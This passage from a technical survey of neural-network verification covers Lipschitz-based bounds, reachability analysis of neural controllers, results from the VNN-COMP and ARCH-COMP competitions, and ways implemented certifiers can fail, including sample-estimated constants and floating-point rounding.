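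Take all inputs within a distance r of a centre c. Let G be the length of the gradient at c, and λ the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at c, or zero if that eigenvalue is negative. Besides K, the method needs a Lipschitz constant K₁ for the gradient and K₂ for the Hessian. The maximum of w is then at most each of the following:

- **Value and K:** w(c) + K·r
- **Gradient and K₁:** w(c) + G·r + K₁·r²/2
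- **Hessian and K₂:** w(c) + G·r + λ·r²/2 + K₂·r³/6

The gradient bound is at least as tight as the value bound when

r ≤ 2(K − G)/K₁,

and the Hessian bound is at least as tight as the gradient bound when

r ≤ 3(K₁ − λ)/K₂.

Neither limit can be negative, because K is at least G and K₁ is at least λ. The gradient helps most where the score is much flatter than its worst-case slope. The three formulas take little compute, so HITAB evaluates them all and keeps the lowest value.

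For example, take w(x) = tanh(x) around c = 1, with K = 1, K₁ ≈ 0.77 and K₂ = 2. The slope at c is 0.42 and the curvature is negative, so λ = 0. The gradient bound is tighter than the value bound up to r = 1.51, and the Hessian bound is tighter than the gradient bound up to r = 1.15.

| Upper bound on tanh | r = 0.5 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Value and K | 1.262 | 0.862 |
| Gradient and K₁ | 1.068 | 0.807 |
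| Hessian and K₂ | 1.013 | 0.804 |
| True maximum | 0.905 | 0.800 |

Entesari and Fazlyab derive the Hessian bound from a Taylor model of the network whose error shrinks with the cube of r. Maximising that model exactly is a hard non-convex problem, so they maximise each term separately and add the maxima, which loses some precision. For w = x₁ + x₂²/2 around the origin, the true maximum is r for any r up to 1, while the gradient and Hessian bounds both give r + r²/2. The error of the Hessian bound can therefore shrink only with the square of r. Its advantage is that it multiplies r² by the curvature at the centre instead of the worst curvature anywhere. Entesari and Fazlyab found that more exact ways of maximising the model gave modest gains for the extra computation.

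For a box, r becomes half the diagonal in the terms with K, K₁ and K₂, and G·r becomes the sum of each partial derivative's absolute value times the half-width in that direction. The λ term becomes n/2 times the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after scaling each coordinate by its half-width, again counting a negative eigenvalue as zero. In a long, thin box, the λ term can exceed the K₁ term however small the box is, so the second condition above doesn't carry over to boxes.

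The main theoretical contribution is a way to certify K₂. If a layer F follows earlier layers a, then for a single input the third derivative of the combination is

F‴·(a′)³ + 3·F″·a′·a″ + F′·a‴.

A bound on each factor gives a bound on the whole, and the method applies a version of this formula for many inputs to the network one layer at a time. It requires activations with bounded second and third derivatives, which excludes ReLU networks because the slope of the ReLU function jumps.

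The experiment used the six-state quadrotor over ten steps, or one second of flight, with a controller that had two hidden layers of 32 tanh units. The baseline was an earlier method that uses the gradient and a local version of K₁. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Tolerance | Method | Branches | Time (s) | Time per branch (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Gradient only | 908,000 | 320 | 0.35 |
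| 0.01 | HITAB | 119,700 | 109 | 0.91 |
| 0.001 | Gradient only | 1,613,000 | 555 | 0.34 |
| 0.001 | HITAB | 434,800 | 531 | 1.22 |

At the looser tolerance, HITAB was almost three times as fast. At the tighter one, the methods differed by 24 seconds, which is less than either method's standard deviation (45 and 37 seconds).

The saving in branches fell from a factor of 7.6 to 3.7 as the tolerance tightened. It should have grown if, as Entesari and Fazlyab write, curvature information is most effective on small boxes. One possible reason for the drop is that a local K₁ approaches the actual curvature as a box shrinks, so the Hessian bound adds less. The experiment compares HITAB only with the most similar method, not with the value bound alone or with bound propagation.

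### Bound propagation through the whole loop

Bound propagation can also avoid much of the wrapping effect. Akinwande and colleagues bound the machine's non-linear dynamics above and below with linear functions, as CROWN does with activations. They then link copies of the controller and machine for all time steps into one graph. Their tool, CLIPPER, normally passes a box from each step to the next. If the resulting sets are too loose to prove the property, it instead carries linear bounds in terms of the initial state through all the steps. In the rotation example every step is linear, so these bounds stay exact and the box after eight steps is the original square.

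CLIPPER can split on a controller's ReLUs, on the initial state or on the state at any later step. In two tests with the same number of splits, allowing splits at later steps made the final set 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the initial state, and took 15% to 25% longer.

The main comparison used 12 problems from the 2025 edition of ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for verifying control systems. CLIPPER produced a result for 10, compared with 8 for CORA, 7 for immrax and 4 for each of three other tools. CLIPPER took 14.6 seconds on the 12-state airplane. No tool solved a 12-state quadrotor problem with 50 steps. CORA, which uses more flexible shapes than boxes, gave the smallest final set on six problems, compared with two for CLIPPER. CORA was also faster on a unicycle and two navigation problems, where the states rotate as the vehicle turns. Akinwande and colleagues attribute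 this to the wrapping error of CLIPPER's boxes.

None of the compared tools uses Lipschitz search. DeepNNC's results can't provide the missing comparison, because CLIPPER analysed discrete-time versions of the machines. A proof about a discrete-time version doesn't automatically hold for a machine that moves continuously.

Other recent methods combine bound propagation with richer descriptions of the reachable set. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) uses Taylor models for the machine and CROWN for the network. CROWN's backward pass usually gives tighter bounds than passing a linear Taylor model forward through the network, because the forward pass relaxes each layer without accounting for later layers, so errors accumulate. The method forces CROWN's upper and lower bounds to have the same slope, so the result is again a Taylor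 model.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, compute exact reachable sets for loops in which ReLU recurrent networks represent both the controller and the machine. Like mixed-integer programming, their method uses a binary variable for each undecided ReLU. These variables accumulate from step to step, so users can limit their number, and the method applies the triangular relaxation to the remaining ReLUs. It can also work backwards to find every initial state that leads to an unsafe one. Even the exact results describe the actual machine only as well as the network imitates it.

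### Proofs without a time limit

Forward reachability over a fixed number of steps gives no guarantee about later steps. A system that starts in an invariant set never leaves it, because every state in the set leads to a state in the set. Proving this requires analyzing only one step of the system, so errors do not build up over many steps. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) looks for such sets using α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines CROWN bounds with splitting.

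Lyapunov functions provide a similar guarantee. Wei and colleagues train a controller and a Lyapunov function together, then prove that, despite bounded disturbances, the function falls everywhere in a region except in a small ball around the target. A machine that starts in the region therefore stays there and ends up near the target. Like HITAB, their search uses values, gradients and Hessians.

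They also show how much the gradient can save in the worst case. For a cube of volume 1 in n dimensions and a tolerance δ, the number of boxes grows at most in proportion to

- (√n·K/δ)ⁿ with the value bound, and
- (n·K₁/δ)^(n/2) with the gradient bound.

For n = 4, K = K₁ = 1 and δ = 0.001, these are 1.6 × 10¹³ and 1.6 × 10⁷. The gradient bound halves the exponent, but the growth with n is still exponential.

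The Lyapunov function's change over time is harder to bound than the function itself, because it also depends on the controller and the machine's dynamics. These times are for proving that the function decreases over time, for Lyapunov networks with one hidden layer. dReal, a general solver for non-linear constraints, runs on CPUs, while the other two tools used a GPU.

| System | State variables | Wei and colleagues | α,β-CROWN | dReal |
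|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 0.71 s | 4.4 s | About 989 s; 2 of 4 runs timed out |
| Third-order system | 3 | 1.3 s | Numerical failure | About 107 s; 3 of 4 runs timed out |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | 13 s | Numerical failure | Over 4 hours |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 506 s | Numerical failure | Over 6 hours |
| Robot arm | 8 | 9.5 hours | Internal error | Over 12 hours |

The failures of α,β-CROWN show a limitation of the software on these formulas, but not how tight its bounds would have been. It did finish every test of a simpler condition, that the Lyapunov function is positive away from the target, taking 14 seconds on the quadrotor and 11 seconds on the robot arm. Wei and colleagues' method took 0.8 and 9 seconds, respectively.

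Halving the Lyapunov network's permitted Lipschitz constant cut the time for the robot arm from 9.5 to 5.1 hours. Wei and colleagues warn against reading this as a real gain, because the Lyapunov function's values also shrink while the tolerance stays at 10⁻⁶.

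## Results of independent verification competitions

In most of the experiments above, the researchers who built one tool also chose the test problems and either ran competing tools or copied their published results. Two yearly competitions reduce this bias by running every tool on the same problems. VNN-COMP covers standalone networks, and ARCH-COMP has a category for neural controllers in feedback loops.

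### How VNN-COMP works

Every network is in ONNX format and every property in VNN-LIB format. The organisers run all tools on rented Amazon machines of equal cost. Each team picks either a machine with 64 virtual CPUs and no GPU, or one of two machines with a GPU and fewer virtual CPUs.

Teams must set their tools' parameters before the final test sets become public, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Teams can still tune for each family of problems. The timetable in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) left more than seven weeks between the deadlines for new benchmarks and tool scripts. The NNV team chooses a different method for each benchmark, while the NeuralSAT team does no benchmark-specific tuning.

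A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing for a timeout or "unknown". There is no bonus for speed. The organisers usually don't know the true answer, so when tools disagree, the one reporting a violation has to supply a valid counterexample.

The organisers then rescale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100 points, and add up each tool's scores. A negative total on a benchmark counts as zero, which limits how much wrong answers can lower a tool's overall score. The regular track consists of the benchmarks that at least half of the participants vote for, and the extended track contains the rest.

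The competition is not completely independent of its entrants. Six of the nine people who wrote the 2026 report also belong to competing teams, and the team behind α,β-CROWN proposed seven of that year's 24 regular benchmarks. From three of these, the team removed instances that plain CROWN proves easily, which also removed easy points for weaker tools. The organisers publish the benchmarks, results and scoring scripts, so outsiders can check the scores.

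### The 2025 results

Eight teams entered in 2025 and one withdrew, so seven tools competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The organisers found that, because of rounding, some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another, so they published two rankings. The strict ranking required a violation on the organisers' machine, and the tolerant ranking allowed an error of one millionth.

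| Tool | Main technique | Strict score | Tolerant score | Wrong answers, strict / tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bound propagation with splitting | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 | 0 / 0 |
| NeuralSAT | Logical search over cases, with bounds on each | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 | 5 / 17 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes with splitting | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 | 0 / 2 |
| CORA | Zonotopes with splitting | 987.2 | 954.6 | 2 / 20 |
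| NNV | Star sets | 796.4 | 697.3 | 0 / 19 |
| nnenum | Star sets | 740.3 | 740.8 | 0 / 0 |
| SobolBox | Sampling and local optimisation | 593.3 | 529.0 | 55 / 437 |

Zonotopes and star sets are shapes that a tool carries through the network layer by layer to enclose the reachable set. A zonotope is always symmetric about its centre, while a star set can be any convex shape with flat sides. Under the tolerant rule, α,β-CROWN achieved the maximum possible score of 1,600, so it was best or equal best on every regular benchmark.

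Under the strict ranking, NeuralSAT received credit for 12 false proofs and CORA for 18 on that year's SoundnessBench, where every instance contained a violation. The tolerant ranking penalised all 30. It also rejected 19 of the 190 proofs that NNV reported for CIFAR-100 image classifiers, so NNV lost all its points on that benchmark and fell below nnenum.

SobolBox's errors are the most relevant to Lipschitz methods, because it also treats the network as a black box. It runs the network at well-spread points, uses local search to look for even lower and higher outputs, and reports a property as proved if the resulting range contains no violation. Its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". On 1,080 sentence-classification problems with 30 inputs, α,β-CROWN found that 433 properties held. SobolBox reported 816 as proved, and the tolerant check found 403 of those wrong.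 A Lipschitz search with too small a K can also report a false property as proved.

SobolBox answered every instance correctly on two other benchmarks, one with two inputs and one with four. Correct answers on problems with few inputs are therefore weak evidence that a sampling method is sound.

### The 2026 results

The current standing comes from the 2026 competition, whose results the organisers presented in Lisbon on July 24. Eleven teams entered 13 tools. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and Ladner and colleagues report these results:

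| Place | Tool | Score, of 2,400 | Instances solved | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 |
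| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN also got the maximum of 600 points on the six extended benchmarks, with Vibecheck second on 574. Vibecheck was new. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent, and it combines most of the techniques that the other leading tools use.

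The last column counts both false proofs and reported violations without a valid counterexample. Agate's developer attributes the tool's poor result partly to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples, so not all of its 955 errors are false proofs. A zero in this column doesn't establish soundness, because a false proof loses points only if some tool submits a counterexample that passes the exact check.

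SuperSimple is a deliberately basic entry that runs a gradient attack and then linear bound propagation, without splitting. It found 1,007 violations, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but produced only 544 proofs, 27% as many. The leading tools are ahead mainly because they prove more of the properties that hold.

### No entrant used Lipschitz optimisation

No team in the 2025 or 2026 competitions describes Lipschitz optimisation as a component of its tool, so there are no results from these competitions for DeepGO, ReachLipBnB or their successors. The absence of these tools is weak evidence that specialists expect other methods to do better on these benchmarks. It may also just mean that nobody has built a Lipschitz tool that reads the standard formats and supports enough types of network.

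The overall ranking would undervalue such a tool anyway, because only six of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026 have six or fewer inputs in every instance. A tool with full marks on those six and no points elsewhere would score 600 and finish 11th, just behind ACT.

A rough calculation suggests which problems a Lipschitz-based entry could handle. If the score stays at least m above the threshold on a box rescaled to edges of length 1, uniform splitting takes about (K√n / 2m)ⁿ network runs. This is the earlier count with m in place of ε.

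ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, has five inputs and a limit of 116 seconds. At a million network evaluations per second, a Lipschitz search would finish in time only if the Lipschitz constant K were at most about 37 times the margin m. TLLVerifyBench has two inputs and allows about ten minutes per instance, so K could be about 35,000 times m. Its largest networks have 67 million parameters and would run far more slowly, but the search looks feasible for the smaller ones. Discarding boxes early would help on both benchmarks.

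### Benchmarks with few inputs

Input splitting is common among the strongest tools on small problems. The teams behind α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and CORA all describe using it, and so does Agate's developer. These are the numbers of instances that five tools solved in 2026:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | CORA | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 184 | 183 |
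| Cersyve | 2–6 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 11 | 12 |
| cGAN | 5 | 21 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 7 | 16 |

The Cersyve benchmark tests whether a network is a valid safety certificate for a controlled machine over its whole state space. The cGAN networks generate an image of a vehicle at a requested distance and then estimate that distance from the image. They have few inputs but up to 68 million parameters.

The ACAS Xu results also show that simple bounds can prove many properties when combined with splitting. Agate, which uses interval arithmetic and input splitting, proved 85 of the 139 properties that hold. SuperSimple, which uses linear bounds without splitting, proved only 54, although its bounds are usually tighter. The error of interval arithmetic, like that of a Lipschitz bound, generally shrinks only in proportion to the width of the box, so Agate is the competition's closest counterpart to ReachLipBnB.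 But α,β-CROWN and PyRAT, which combine splitting with tighter bounds, proved all 139. Agate also proved none of the six Cersyve properties that hold.

In 2025 the α,β-CROWN team extended its input splitting with a technique from *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, that uses linear constraints to remove parts of a box that cannot contain a violation. The team reports that this cut both the problem size and the running time by more than half when verifying neural Lyapunov functions.

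### ARCH-COMP and neural controllers

Five tools took part in ARCH-COMP's neural-controller category in 2025, and four of them returned in 2026 to face the same 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the four, and none uses Lipschitz search:

- CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, a variant of zonotopes that can have curved sides.
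- CROWN-Reach bounds the controller with CROWN and the machine with Taylor models.
- JuliaReach bounds the controller with zonotopes and the machine with Taylor models.
- immrax combines CROWN with intervals or polytopes.

The table gives the time in seconds for each proof. Where the team reported splitting the initial set into a fixed number of boxes, that number is in brackets. A dash means the report lists no result.

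| Problem | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 8.0 | 10.5 | – | 7.1 (21) |
| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | 2.3 | 22 (25) | 33 (225) | 7.6 |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 412 | 135 (640) | – | Not proved |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | Not proved | 67 (225) | – | 825 (72) |
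| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 | 3,466 (1,024) | – | Not proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Not proved | – | – | Not proved |

CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach showed within seven seconds that the airplane and the more robust double-pendulum controller violate their requirements. CORA and CROWN-Reach both proved the quadrotor property, which no tool had been able to prove in tests by Akinwande and colleagues. No tool proved the cart-and-pole property as stated, but CORA succeeded after its team shrank the set of starting states to 40% of its original width in each dimension.

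The navigation results show that the training method can greatly affect verification time. CORA needed recursive splitting and 412 seconds to verify the standard controller, but only 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points.

Sasaki and colleagues do not rank the tools. They warn that the choice of benchmarks may favour some of them and that running times depend on the programming language. Between 2025 and 2026, JuliaReach's time for the double pendulum fell from 40 to 14 minutes after its developers reworked its Taylor-model software, but the set of problems that the four tools could solve barely changed.

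Some tools also analysed different versions of the same benchmark. The benchmarks update the controller's command at fixed intervals, but immrax models the command as changing continuously. It therefore found a violation for the single pendulum, while the other three tools proved the property. In VerticalCAS, another collision-avoidance benchmark, the requirement covers every acceleration that the pilot may choose. The organisers allowed tools to use a fixed rule instead, such as always taking the middle value, so a proof under that rule covers only some of the pilot's choices.

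The controllers are also small, with at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, so success on these benchmarks is little evidence that a tool can verify control loops containing a large image network.

### Why one ranking can mislead

The ARCH-COMP table has no overall winner. CORA was about 100 times as fast as CROWN-Reach on the quadrotor, but failed on the double pendulum, which CROWN-Reach verified in about a minute. An engineer working with one of these systems would learn more from the results for that system than from an average over all the benchmarks.

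A tool's overall VNN-COMP score also doesn't show how its performance varies across benchmarks. In 2026, α,β-CROWN scored 56 points below the maximum, so at least one other tool beat it on at least one benchmark. nnenum finished 11th but solved all 62 instances of a benchmark with networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts, while sixth-placed CORA solved 45.

Each benchmark is worth 100 points regardless of its size, so one Cersyve instance counts 90 times as much as one of the 1,080 sentence-classification problems. Bright solved more instances than NNV and CORA but finished below both, largely because it entered only 11 benchmarks.

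A higher benchmark score may not mean that a tool proved more, because the scoring does not distinguish proofs from probabilistic guarantees. On an object-detection benchmark in 2025, NNV solved 71 of 72 instances and α,β-CROWN solved 61. NNV's developers say that for some larger networks they use a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. If they used it on this benchmark, NNV may not have proved more instances than α,β-CROWN.

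The tools fail on different problems, so running several can settle more cases than running the best one alone. Each case needs only one valid proof, so an engineer could try CORA first and give the unsolved cases to CROWN-Reach. But if the engineer accepts a proof from any tool, a single false proof makes the combined result wrong.

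## Tests of whether the implemented tools keep their guarantees

A soundness proof covers an algorithm under stated assumptions, but a program that implements it can still return false results if it uses an unproved Lipschitz constant, ignores rounding errors or contains an ordinary bug. Competitions do not catch every such error.

### Constants estimated from samples

Ruan and colleagues prove that DeepGO converges if K is valid, then add a rule for estimating K during the search. After each evaluation, the rule multiplies the steepest slope between neighbouring evaluated points by a number η above 1 and sets K to the result. Zhang and colleagues use the same rule in DeepAgn.

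The rule can fail on V(x) = |x| over the interval [−1, 0.9], with η = 1.1 and ε = 0.01. V is 1 and 0.9 at the endpoints, so the slope between them is about 0.053 in absolute value and K is about 0.058. The sawtooth formula gives a lower bound of 0.895. The lowest value found so far is 0.9, which is within 0.01 of that bound, so the search stops. It reports that V never falls below 0.895, although V(0) = 0.

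This failure follows from the published formula. Neither paper describes a safeguard beyond η > 1, such as a minimum K or a minimum number of evaluations, though the released programs may contain one.

After the search has evaluated only the endpoints a and b, the gap between its bounds is always

u − l = (η − 1)·|w(b) − w(a)|/2.

If this gap is at most ε, the search stops at once, however the score varies in between. DeepGO's image experiments used ε = 0.05. Confidences lie between 0 and 1, so with η = 1.1 and a single varying pixel, the gap could never exceed 0.05 and every search would stop after two runs of the network. Ruan and colleagues don't report a value for η or say whether they used the rule in these experiments.

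A larger η sometimes helps. With η = 2, the search on V goes on to evaluate x = 0.425, finds a slope of 1 between that point and x = 0.9, and sets K = 2, which is valid. But no η helps on [−1, 1], where V has the same score at both ends, so the estimate is 0, as it was for DeepNNC on T.

Ruan and colleagues argue that the rule does not compromise convergence, because the steepest observed slope approaches the steepest true slope in the limit. But the search stops long before that limit, as it does in DeepNNC. If K is too small, the search stops even sooner, before it can find the steeper slopes that would correct K. When several inputs vary, a single inner search that stops too early can make the final bound false.

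In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, DeepAgn returned a false safe radius when the Lipschitz constant K was set to 0.1, while every K of at least 1 gave what they describe as the exact radius. Larger values took more iterations. The guarantee therefore depends on K, and K = 1 could be far too small for another network. This dependence is hard to reconcile with their claim that DeepAgn gives provable guarantees without access to the network's parameters. Someone who sees only the outputs can compare runs with different values of K, but agreement between the runs doesn't prove that any of the values is valid.

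GeoRobust, the tool for rotated and rescaled images, estimates its lower bound differently, by taking the box with the lowest centre score and subtracting the steepest observed slope times the box's size. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the result is a lower bound only if this box contains the global minimum. That condition would remain even if a correct Lipschitz constant K replaced the observed slope. Suppose K = 1, the box with the lowest centre score has a score of 0.4 and a half-width of 0.02, and another box has a centre score of 0.5 and a half-width of 0.17. The formula gives 0.38, but the score in the larger box could be as low as 0.33. Wang and colleagues also note that the estimate changes whenever the search finds a steeper slope. A proved lower bound would stay valid whatever the search found later.

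### Why queries alone cannot certify a network

No better estimation rule can solve this problem. Suppose a tool knows nothing about a score w except its values at N points. Choose a point c that the tool did not evaluate, and a distance r so small that every evaluated point is further than r from c, measured by the sum of the coordinate differences. Now cut a dent of depth M into the score:

w′(x) = w(x) − ReLU(M − (M/r)·Σ|xᵢ − cᵢ|).

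The two scores are equal at every evaluated point, so a deterministic tool would evaluate the same points for w′ as for w, stop at the same time and return the same lower bound. But w′(c) is M lower than w(c), and we can choose M large enough to make that bound false for w′.

Knowing that the score comes from a ReLU network doesn't rule out the dent. Each |xᵢ − cᵢ| takes two ReLUs, so adding the dent to a network with n inputs takes only 2n + 1 more units. A certified K does rule out dents that are steeper than K allows.

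Random queries give a weaker guarantee. If 1,000 random inputs all satisfy a property, then with 95% confidence less than about 0.3% of the box violates it. This bound doesn't show where any violations are or how severe they could be.

An important exception is when the inputs can take only finitely many values, because a tool can then try them all. A pixel in an 8-bit image has 256 possible values, so varying one pixel takes 256 runs and varying three takes about 17 million. At a million runs per second, three pixels take about 17 seconds, but eight would take more than half a million years. Trying every input proves the property for the deployed program on that machine, including the effects of rounding, without any Lipschitz constant.

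### The dispute over CLEVER

Researchers had already argued in 2018 about Lipschitz constants estimated from samples. CLEVER is a score that estimates how far an input can move before a classifier changes its label. It divides the margin between two classes by an estimate of the margin's local Lipschitz constant. It estimates this constant by computing gradients at random points near the input and fitting an extreme value distribution to their norms.

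Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample adds a staircase function in front of an ordinary network to round each pixel to one of 255 levels, which barely changes the images. But the staircase is flat except at its jumps, so the gradient is almost surely zero at the randomly sampled points, and CLEVER rates a fragile network as perfectly robust.

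CLEVER is meant only for Lipschitz continuous functions, and a staircase function isn't one. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a steep ramp, which makes the function Lipschitz continuous. Narrowing the ramps makes the chance that any sample lands on one as small as desired. This argument is the same as the dent argument, but applies to gradients instead of scores.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues, who developed CLEVER, replied the same year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). They describe the score as a tool for designers who can see how their network processes its input. Such a designer can spot the staircase and ignore it when computing gradients, because its output nearly equals its input. They tested this approach on a 121-layer ImageNet classifier with two kinds of preprocessing that hide gradients. For the most likely wrong label, the average score fell from 0.142 to 0.102 when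 the images had only three bits per colour, and to 0.115 with JPEG compression. The preprocessing therefore no longer made the network look more robust.

Weng and colleagues conclude that their results remedy Goodfellow's concerns. The results do so for a staircase that the designer knows about, but they don't answer his main objection, because steep regions can also arise inside a trained network, where nobody knows to look for them. In all their tests, the average CLEVER score was below the average perturbation that a strong attack needed. That would be true of a real lower bound, but it could also be true of a score that is too high for some images. Weng and colleagues call CLEVER an estimated lower bound, although Zhang and colleagues later listed it among verification tools that return a "verified safe radius".

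A staircase function that rounds a network's inputs still allows a proof if the network has a certified Lipschitz constant K. If rounding moves any input by at most s, two inputs a distance d apart are at most d + 2s apart after rounding, so the output changes by at most K·(d + 2s). The 2Ks term remains however close the inputs are. Floating-point arithmetic needs the same kind of correction.

### Rounding in the network and in the verifier

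The float32 format keeps 24 significant binary digits of each number, or about seven decimal digits, and rounds the result of every operation to fit. Near 100 million, neighbouring float32 numbers are 8 apart. Suppose a network computes V(x) = |x|, adds 100 million and then subtracts 100 million. In exact arithmetic the output is |x|. In float32, the sum rounds to 100 million for every x between −1 and 1, so the output is always 0.

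The statement "the output is at least 0.6 whenever x is between 0.6 and 1" is then true of the exact network but false of the deployed one. Lipschitz search, linear bound propagation and mixed-integer programming could each prove it, because all three usually analyse the exact network. The large constant doesn't affect K, because biases cancel in differences.

The result also depends on the order of operations. Subtracting the 100 million from itself first and then adding V(x) gives the right answer. Szász and colleagues identify precision and the order of operations as the two most significant problems for verifying deployed networks. The same weights can behave differently on another machine or in another version of the same software.

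A verifier's own arithmetic is also inexact. A tool can compute a Lipschitz constant K that is slightly too small, linear bound propagation can accumulate rounding errors over long sums of coefficients, and a mixed-integer solver accepts constraints that hold only approximately. The standard remedy is outward rounding, which rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up so that the exact value stays between them. This accounts for rounding in the verifier's calculation, but a bound that is correct for the network in exact arithmetic may still not hold for the deployed network.

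*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that floating-point errors can make real verifiers return false results. Its search method finds inputs that break the guarantees of complete verifiers. Complete verifiers are especially vulnerable because they can call an input safe when the nearest violation is only just outside the permitted region, which leaves no margin for error. CROWN's looser bounds leave more margin, but an attacker who can change the network's design or weights can exploit CROWN as well. The paper recommends modelling floating-point arithmetic in both the verifier and the network, or using quantised networks, which avoid floating-point arithmetic.

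### A machine-checked Lipschitz certifier

Some bugs have nothing to do with a subtle theory of rounding. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray examined an earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues. That program computes K once from the norms of the layers. It then runs the network on an image and certifies every input within a distance r if, for each other class,

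margin > K·r.

This is the simplest Lipschitz method, with one evaluation and no search. Even so, they found three ways to make the program certify inputs that were not robust:

- To avoid dividing by zero, the program added a billionth to the length of a vector before rescaling it. When a layer's weights were small, this made the layer's norm, and so K, too small.
- If all classes had exactly the same score, the program certified the output at any distance, although the smallest change could alter the label.
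- For extremely small weights, rounding reduced K to zero.

They exploited the error in the vector length on an ordinary MNIST classifier. Repeatedly halving the weights of one layer and doubling those of the next leaves the network's behaviour essentially the same, but it eventually made the program give wrong results. The program reported that 98.42% of test images were correctly classified and robust at a distance of 1.58. Attacks found counterexamples within that distance for 8,682 of the 10,000 images.

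Tobler and colleagues then wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks a mathematical proof about the code itself. They replaced the power method, which approaches a matrix's norm from below, with Gram iteration, which approaches it from above. Starting from M₀ = W, it computes

Mᵢ₊₁ = MᵢᵀMᵢ

and uses the bound

‖W‖ ≤ ‖Mₙ‖_F^(1/2ⁿ),

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For the 2 × 2 identity matrix, whose norm is 1, the successive bounds are 1.41, 1.19 and 1.09, and after 12 iterations the bound is 1.0001. Stopping early gives a looser bound but never a false one.

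The certifier uses exact fractions and tracks the error whenever it shortens a number. On a globally robust MNIST network, it certified 95.74% of test images at a distance of 0.3, nearly as many as the unverified program, which certified 95.76%. Attacks showed that at most 97.46% could be robust. The exact arithmetic is slow, and computing the constants took 17 minutes for this network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network.

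The Dafny proof takes a few standard facts of linear algebra as axioms and covers only fully connected ReLU networks without biases. It also models the network in exact arithmetic, so it does not address how the deployed network differs from the exact one.

### Does a loose constant absorb the rounding?

Lipschitz certificates usually have slack, because most images pass the check easily and the Lipschitz bound K overestimates how fast the margin changes. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether this slack protects the Dafny certifier from rounding errors in the network.

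Implemented tools do not always keep their guarantees. On each of three image networks, Murray found 30 pairs of inputs that break a certificate when the network runs in float32. The distances were tiny, between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. Murray then looked for failures that would matter to a user, with real test images, 8-bit pixels and the usual certified distances. This search found none, but it was not exhaustive.

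An attacker who controls the weights can change that. Murray added a bias of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled it in the output layer, much like the example with V above. Test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found an image within the certified distance that received a different label. Similar changes broke 204 certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9% of those issued for that dataset).

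Increasing K would not fix this, because a floating-point network is not a Lipschitz function in any useful sense. Rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount even when two inputs are almost identical. (A computer has only finitely many inputs, so some constant technically exists, but it can be astronomically large.) Murray therefore keeps K for the exact network and adds a separate term for rounding:

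margin > K·r + D.

D bounds the effect of rounding on the margin at every input within distance r of the image. To compute D, the method bounds the error that each layer introduces and how much later layers can amplify that error. It also checks that no number can become too large for the format. Running the network in higher precision before deployment can tighten D.

The table shows the percentage of test images that the network classified correctly and each method proved robust. GPUPoly is a bound-propagation tool that also accounts for rounding in the network.

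| Dataset | Murray, exact | Murray, float32 | GPUPoly, exact | GPUPoly, float32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
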